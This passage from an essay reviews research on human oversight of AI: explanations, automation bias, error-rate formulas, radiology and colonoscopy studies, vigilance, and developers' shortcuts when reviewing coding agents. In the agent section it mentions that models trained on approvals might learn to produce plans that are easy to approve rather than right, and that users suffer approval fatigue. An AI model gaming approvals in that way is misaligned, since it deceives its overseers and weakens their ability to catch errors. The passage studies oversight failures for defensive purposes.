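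On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's suggestion and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the suggestion and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even when a person had written the explanations. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the suggested answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, it improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot anyway.

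In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a more dangerous situation, in which the AI made systematic errors. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

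In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Another University of Michigan version of the article gives an example in which the heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

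| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped modestly, but not enough to make up for the 11-point loss. These errors were visible in the sense used earlier, since the clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's other results. The 73% baseline shows that the cases were also hard, and a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis may find it difficult to dismiss a confident suggestion just because the heatmap highlights the collar bone.

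### Explanations that make an answer checkable

According to Fok and Weld, explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their main example, the task is to decide whether a maze has a way out. If an AI answers only "yes", a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check works even if the AI did not find the path in the way the drawing suggests, so an explanation can help people catch errors without accurately describing how the AI reached its answer.

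Highlighting the words behind an AI's classification of a film review may not help people catch a mistake. For example, a review may praise the special effects at the start and call the film terrible at the end. If the AI wrongly classifies the review as positive, it can highlight the praise, and a reader who doesn't read the rest has no reason to suspect an error. A poor explanation can also lead someone to reject a correct answer.

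Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three other comparisons, but there, showing only the AI's answer and confidence worked just as well. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern needed confirmation from later trials.

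Explanations are better suited to catching false alarms than to catching misses. If a network marks a suspected tumour, the radiologist can look at the marked spot. If it classifies a scan as clear, it has nothing to mark, so the radiologist has to read the whole scan to check the result. Similarly, a path drawn through a wall of a maze is visibly wrong, but it does not prove that the maze has no way out.

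*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, now an old model, were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the model's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors, which seems at first to contradict the sceptics.

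The study's own figures cast doubt on this. The model was right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so some radiologists received better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison also leaves out cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference. More importantly, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25 to 31% of the time without it. The reasoning may well have made correct diagnoses more convincing, but there is little sign that it made wrong ones easier to reject.

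*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern more clearly in an experiment with 240 participants on used-car prices. Explanations improved decisions on average but made people more inclined to follow the AI's advice, right or wrong. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People trusted the final estimate more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time in either case.

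Heatmaps have not done much better in medical tests. In a study summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. However, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) found that people without medical training who had misread a radiology report sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing an AI's explanation for a wrong answer. The explanation may have prompted them to reconsider a text they could check themselves.

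### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a better explanation may not be enough. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that help users understand the AI from those that make users weigh the evidence themselves. Cognitive forcing, which is in the second group, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think, as a checklist or a compulsory pause does in a hospital.

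*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing designs, which are meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, on 199 people recruited online. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

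| Condition | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people with forcing must have done roughly five points worse on the rest. They caught more errors but also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, which matters for condition 5 of the argument for human backup.

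Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and tended to prefer and trust the systems with which they caught fewer errors. When they had to choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, only those who enjoy mental effort caught significantly more of the AI's errors with the forcing designs. Forcing also takes time. A doctor can often spare 30 seconds, but a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time.

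A more radical design is the "evaluative" AI that Fok and Weld describe. It presents evidence for and against several answers but recommends none, leaving the choice to the person. Spitzer and colleagues' results suggest that merely listing alternatives does not achieve this. When GPT-4 gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80% of the time, far more often than when it gave only one. The ranked list still recommended one answer, and the other four may have made that recommendation look more thorough.

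Zhang and Hußmann prefer tools that the user steers. One of their examples is a tool that retrieves medical images similar to the patient's and lets the doctor mark the important region or adjust which features count. Bad search results are much less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, because the doctor can see that the images do not match and refine the search. But the doctor still has to make the diagnosis, so the hospital saves less time.

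### What opacity adds to the first condition

When a person can see the situation independently of the network, opacity makes errors only a little harder to spot. The driver approaching the broken-down lorry doesn't need to know why the network failed to register it, and wouldn't have time to read an explanation. Learning about the car's weaknesses beforehand is more useful, because a driver who knows that it often misses stationary vehicles can brake at once instead of waiting to see whether the car will. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, likewise expect explanations to help drivers match their trust to what the car can do, and to help developers find faults.

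Opacity matters much more when the error is hidden. If a network has removed a lesion from an image, a heatmap cannot highlight it, because no pixels in the image show it anymore. The radiologist then needs to know when the network tends to fail, which nobody can work out from its weights. That takes testing on each type of scanner and patient, repeated after every update. Without those tests, the radiologist knows at most the network's average accuracy, which doesn't help them tell whether a particular image is missing a lesion.

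## The error rate of a person and a network together

A person who can see a network's errors will still miss some, and will sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. Supervision makes a system more accurate only if the person removes more errors than they add. That depends partly on how many errors the network makes.

### A formula for the combined error rate

Suppose a network classifies chest scans and a doctor reviews every result. Let e be the network's error rate. The miss rate, m, is the probability that the doctor fails to correct a given wrong output. The false override rate, s, is the probability that the doctor replaces a given correct output with a wrong one.

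A final result can be wrong because the network made an error and the doctor did not correct it, which has probability e × m. It can also be wrong because the network was right and the doctor overruled it, which has probability (1 − e) × s. These cannot both happen on the same scan, so the combined error rate E is their sum:

E = e·m + (1 − e)·s

Without the doctor, the error rate would be e. Review therefore helps only if

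e(1 − m) > (1 − e)s

The left side is the share of all scans on which the doctor corrects an error, and the right side is the share on which the doctor introduces one. The following table applies this to 10,000 scans, with invented rates.

| | e = 2%, m = 30%, s = 1% | e = 0.5%, m = 50%, s = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Network's errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 140 | 25 |
| Errors the doctor misses | 60 | 25 |
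| Errors the doctor introduces | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors in the final results | 158 | about 125 |
| Combined error rate | about 1.6% | about 1.2% |

With the weaker network, review lowers the error rate from 2% to about 1.6%. With the better network, review more than doubles the error rate, from 0.5% to about 1.2%, even though the doctor corrects half of the network's errors. The doctor overrules correct outputs at the same rate in both cases, but the better network makes far fewer errors for the doctor to correct. Review of the better network avoids raising the error rate only if the doctor overrules at most about one correct output in 400. With the weaker network, the limit is about one in 70.

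The formula counts all errors equally, but some may do more harm than others. With the better network, the doctor removes 25 errors and adds about 100, so review is still worthwhile if each removed error would have done more than four times as much harm as each added one. This is plausible if the network mostly misses tumours and the doctor mostly orders unnecessary follow-up scans, but less plausible in driving, where a needless swerve can also kill someone.

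### Measuring the miss rate

A hospital cannot work out the miss rate, the share of the network's errors that a doctor fails to catch, from the doctor's general accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone misreads 500 of 10,000 scans, and the network misreads 100. The miss rate could be 100% if the network's 100 errors are all among the doctor's 500, and zero if none of them are. The doctor is right 95% of the time in both cases, so the hospital has to check how the doctor does on the scans the network misread.

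The doctor also has to see the network's output during the test, because the output can change the doctor's answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law school questions. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, showing people the AI's wrong suggestions from the start raised their error rate on those questions from 51% to 92%. Using 51% as the miss rate would have greatly overestimated the value of human review.

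A low error rate makes the miss rate harder to measure. If a network is wrong on 0.5% of scans, a hospital has to review 10,000 scans to see about 50 errors, and it also needs a reliable way to tell which outputs were wrong.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same cases

Condition 2 of the argument for human backup is that the person does not fail on the same cases as the network. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, test this with a measure called error consistency. Two observers agree on a picture if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. Some agreement happens by chance. For example, if each observer is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. Error consistency, written κ, measures agreement beyond this level:

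κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers actually agree on 84% of pictures, κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. If each has an error rate h, the probability that one is wrong when the other is wrong is therefore κ + (1 − κ)h. This is the fraction of the network's errors that a supervisor would miss if they answered without seeing its output.

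Geirhos and colleagues compared standard image networks with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table gives κ for these pictures and the miss rate that would follow if each observer had an error rate of 20%.

| Pair of observers | κ | Miss rate if both err on 20% of pictures |
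|---|---|---|
| A person and the network ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 26% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 46% |
| ResNet-50 and the network CORnet-S | 0.71 | 77% |

A person would therefore be a much better backup for one of these networks than an equally accurate second network would. The advantage was smaller for silhouettes, on which people and the better networks shared more errors.

Newer networks are more accurate, but their errors have not become much more like people's. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models on pictures with artificial distortions, such as bent vertical strips or a mosaic of smaller images. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4, roughly as in earlier work, but the best models now matched or outperformed the best human observers on most distortions. A supervisor may therefore make different errors from the network and still be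 no better than it at recognising strange pictures. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) likewise found that models and people make reliably different errors when they read charts.

Klein and colleagues confirmed that people resemble each other more than they resemble networks, but found that many reported differences between networks could be due to chance. They also warn that κ is unreliable when observers are almost always right. If one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does. They recommend tests on which observers are right about 75% of the time, and no more than 90%. A network fit to drive a car should be right much more often than that on ordinary roads, so these experiments give only weak evidence about its rare failures.

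Someone can also alter a picture so that people and networks make the same error. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added patterns to pictures until ten networks misclassified them, for example as a dog instead of a cat. To make the networks more like people, the researchers added a layer that imitated the blur at the edge of human vision. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same pattern added upside down, so the pattern did more than reduce the picture's quality. When neither answer was right, as with an aeroplane in a test about cats and dogs, people tended to choose the animal that the pattern was meant to suggest.

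The alterations were large enough to notice and generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Drivers normally look at a road sign for longer than 71 milliseconds, so the experiment does not establish that altered signs would fool them. It does suggest that people who have time only for a glance may make the same error as the network, even if they would catch it with a longer look.

Differences between human and machine errors are most useful when the person and the network judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) notes that the benefits of this method are well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combined groups of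 people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed. A supervisor who sees the network's answer first may lose some of this benefit by adopting its errors.

### How a better network can make supervision worse

The formula treats e and m as separate numbers, but a network's error rate can affect how well a person supervises it. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, examine this problem for test cars with a safety driver, who watches the automation and takes over when it fails. They argue that a company must support three claims before it can call such testing safe: that the driver is alert and able to respond in time, that the driver handles failures adequately, and that the kind and frequency of failures are compatible with effective human supervision.

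The third claim is necessary because people may supervise a system less well as its failures become rarer. Koopman and Osyk divide the possibilities into five regions:

1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. The company should stop the test and continue development.
2. The automation fails fairly often but works most of the time. The driver is likely to stay attentive because another failure may be only minutes away. The main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue.
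3. The automation fails infrequently. The driver may lose focus, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. The automation fails very infrequently and detects most of its failures. If it warns the driver early enough, even a fairly inattentive driver may be able to keep the car acceptably safe.
5. The automation almost never fails. The driver is there in case this expectation is wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would respond.

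Koopman and Osyk expect supervision to be most dangerous when failures are infrequent but not yet very rare. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves of how safety changes as the automation improves. The next table shows the same effect with invented numbers.

| Miles between automation failures | Share of failures the driver misses | Miles between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
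| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 |

When the distance between failures rises from 100 to 10,000 miles, the automation fails 100 times less often, but the driver becomes 200 times more likely to miss each failure. Unhandled failures therefore happen twice as often. At a million miles between failures, the automation is reliable enough to make up for a driver who misses half of them.

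Koopman and Osyk recommend stricter attention checks and continued training during the middle stage, until the automation alone is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver. A company might be tempted to relax supervision before then as its cars improve.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman extends the argument to cars that people buy. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but a driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 in a row will probably not be ready when it fails to stop at the next. Koopman therefore considers a car that stops automatically at most traffic lights arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows to watch for the lights.

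If Koopman and Osyk are right, experiments with frequent errors underestimate how often people miss rare ones. The AI in the meal experiment was wrong on a quarter of the questions, far more often than a usable driving system would be. A hospital that tests its doctors by adding many known errors to their work would have the same problem, since the doctors might become more careful than usual.

### Comparing the combination with the better party alone

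*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper expresses the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A positive g means the combination did better.

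On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments covered by the review, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI were right 90% of the time. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI were right 69% of the time, less than the AI alone.

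The combined error formula puts limits on the miss rate and the false override rate. With the birds, errors fell from 27% to 10%, so the miss rate was at most 10/27, or about 37%. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have spoiled at least 4 of every 73 right answers, a false override rate of at least about 5.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

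Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2026) update on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. AI agents selected and analysed 420 papers, with small checks by the researchers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons with people alone also had results for the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which might be an alternative to having a person check every output. This was a correlation, so the division of work may not have caused the improvement.

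The average loss may not apply to every form of supervision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Berger and colleagues object that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the review's 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The average g against the better party was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither clearly differed from zero. Among conditions with AI explanations, the difference was larger, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

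These comparisons were between different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. Feedback is also harder to provide in many safety-critical tasks. A radiologist may learn about a missed tumour only months later, and a driver whose car rarely fails has few failures to learn from.

Talking with an AI may also work better than just receiving its advice. In another part of their study, Riedl and Weidmann analysed answers from 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 71% of the time. People who could talk with GPT-4o did better than people or GPT-4o alone, and improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone.

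A person and a network together also do not always need to outperform the better of the two alone. If the law forbids leaving a decision to an AI, a hospital needs to know whether its doctors do better with the AI than without it, as people did on average in both reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues add that in radiology it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy if that person prevents rare errors with very serious consequences. A hospital that relies on this argument has to check that its doctors catch those errors, because doctors could correct many trivial mistakes and still miss the same tumours as the network.

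## What supervising a reliable machine does to attention and skill

Koopman and Osyk's warning about test cars assumes that people supervise a system less well as its failures become rarer. If so, automation undermines the third condition of the argument for human backup, that the person is attentive and skilled when an error occurs. The classic argument for this view dates from 1983 and concerns factories and power plants.

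### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make the problems with its human operator worse. Her argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.
2. People cannot pay attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.
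3. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who only watches gets none.
4. A takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary control.

She concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

An alarm can monitor some of the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make these decisions better or faster than a person can. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

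Lack of practice affects both physical skill and knowledge. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may overshoot too, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, which someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do.

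Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, with few experiments, and its premises apply to some tasks more than others. A radiologist who reads every scan still gets practice, whether or not a network has read it first, and a driver whose car steers itself on motorways still gets practice in town. Inattention can set in within an hour, whereas lost skill takes much longer to show. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

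### Four ways to miss a failure

At least four different things can go wrong when a person supervises a reliable machine. People often attribute all of them to "complacency", but what helps with one may not help with another.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a signal, declines over a long watch. Bainbridge relied on experiments by Mackworth, who studied radar operators' work for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. They still caught most of them, so Bainbridge's statement that nobody can stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour is too strong for this task. But the pointer made a dozen double jumps every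 half-hour, and a good automated system fails far less often.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. If the same rates applied to a doctor checking 10,000 scans that include 50 network errors, the doctor would miss about 15 of the errors. A test in which half of the scans contained errors would lead us to expect only three or four misses.

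Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can affect a rested person on the first case of the morning, even when the machine errs often. The mammography experiments described below show it most clearly.

Finally, a person can lose situation awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those whose computer had made all the decisions took longer to decide by themselves after it failed. They had noticed the relevant information but understood less of what it meant. Likewise, a driver can see the lorry ahead without having thought about whether the next lane is free.

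### Why more automation makes failures harder to handle

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and ranked systems by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation, and people had less work. But when the automation failed, more automation meant worse performance and less situation awareness.

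The damage was most likely once automation went beyond supplying information to selecting actions. A person who receives only information still has to decide what to do with it, and so keeps some practice and some understanding of the situation. A car that only displays a warning about a lorry leaves the driver to decide whether to brake, but a Level 2 car normally brakes automatically.

The meta-analysis cannot show whether better routine performance outweighs the worse response to failures for a particular car or hospital, because researchers set how often failures occur in their experiments so that there are enough to measure the response.

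### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects doctors from automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the findings are. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

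| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, a mistake that can lead to needless tests and biopsies.

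The table does not show how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists did without AI, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can differ only in degree of suspicion.

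A later experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham included the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The typical reader detected 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when using the tool.

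The tool's false alarms did no such harm. Of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the typical reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the tool. This fits the earlier point that false alarms are easier to check than misses. But readers may also have become more reluctant to call patients back in the second round. That could explain part of both results, since they would then have cleared more healthy patients and missed more cancers. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations because it was a small pilot and the round with AI always came second.

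### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The mammography experiments measured what doctors do while AI is helping them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors work without AI after getting used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

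Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not others, according to a schedule. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in about the three months before the introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

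Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that met the study's criteria rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records did not show. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

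In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done without it in the first period. Yet in 20 randomised trials, AI had raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. Something unrelated to AI, such as a change in the patients, could also have lowered detection both with and without it.

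If AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when working without it. That would be a change in attention, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

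*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI assistance. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) measuring 5 millimetres or more. This measure does not need laboratory results, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size.

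| Doctors in Norway | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but their apparent gain afterwards was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors took part for about two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Learning is less likely to have hidden a loss among the experienced doctors, and their results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely.

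Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a centre where half of the examination rooms had AI for three years. The doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland, but their detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who had already been good at finding adenomas even improved.

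Henry and East (2026) responded that the Japanese data suggest a different problem, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and only 16 in the equally large group examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to overlook them with or without AI. They think it more likely that the groups differed in some unmeasured way, since the study did not assign patients at random. Their explanation is plausible, but the lack of random assignment also limits what the study can show about deskilling.

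*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. There is considerably stronger evidence that AI's wrong suggestions mislead doctors while they are using it.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

People who use AI agents to write software face similar problems. An agent may ask for permission many times during a task, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The researchers add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, that version may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than right.

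Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
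- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library themselves.

One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing agents helps only if they make different errors, and the image networks in the previous section shared many of theirs. The developers also found code they had not written harder to understand, so even a small correction could take a long time. Some were much stricter with important software, and one read and approved every line.

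Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and the study did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks produce more code to review, which makes shortcuts more tempting.

### Which remedies work

Regular breaks help people stay vigilant. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection rate did not decline as it usually did. Rotating several people through a monitoring job can have the same benefit. But a rested radiologist can still follow a wrong suggestion, and a person driving alone has nobody to take turns with.

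Inserted test failures address the problem that people often miss rare targets. In a follow-up to their luggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. Afterwards, people missed fewer of the rare targets, whereas several attempts to make them more careful did not work. They missed fewer because they were more willing to report a target, not because they were better at spotting one, so the method also brings more false alarms. In a hospital, this could raise the false override rate.

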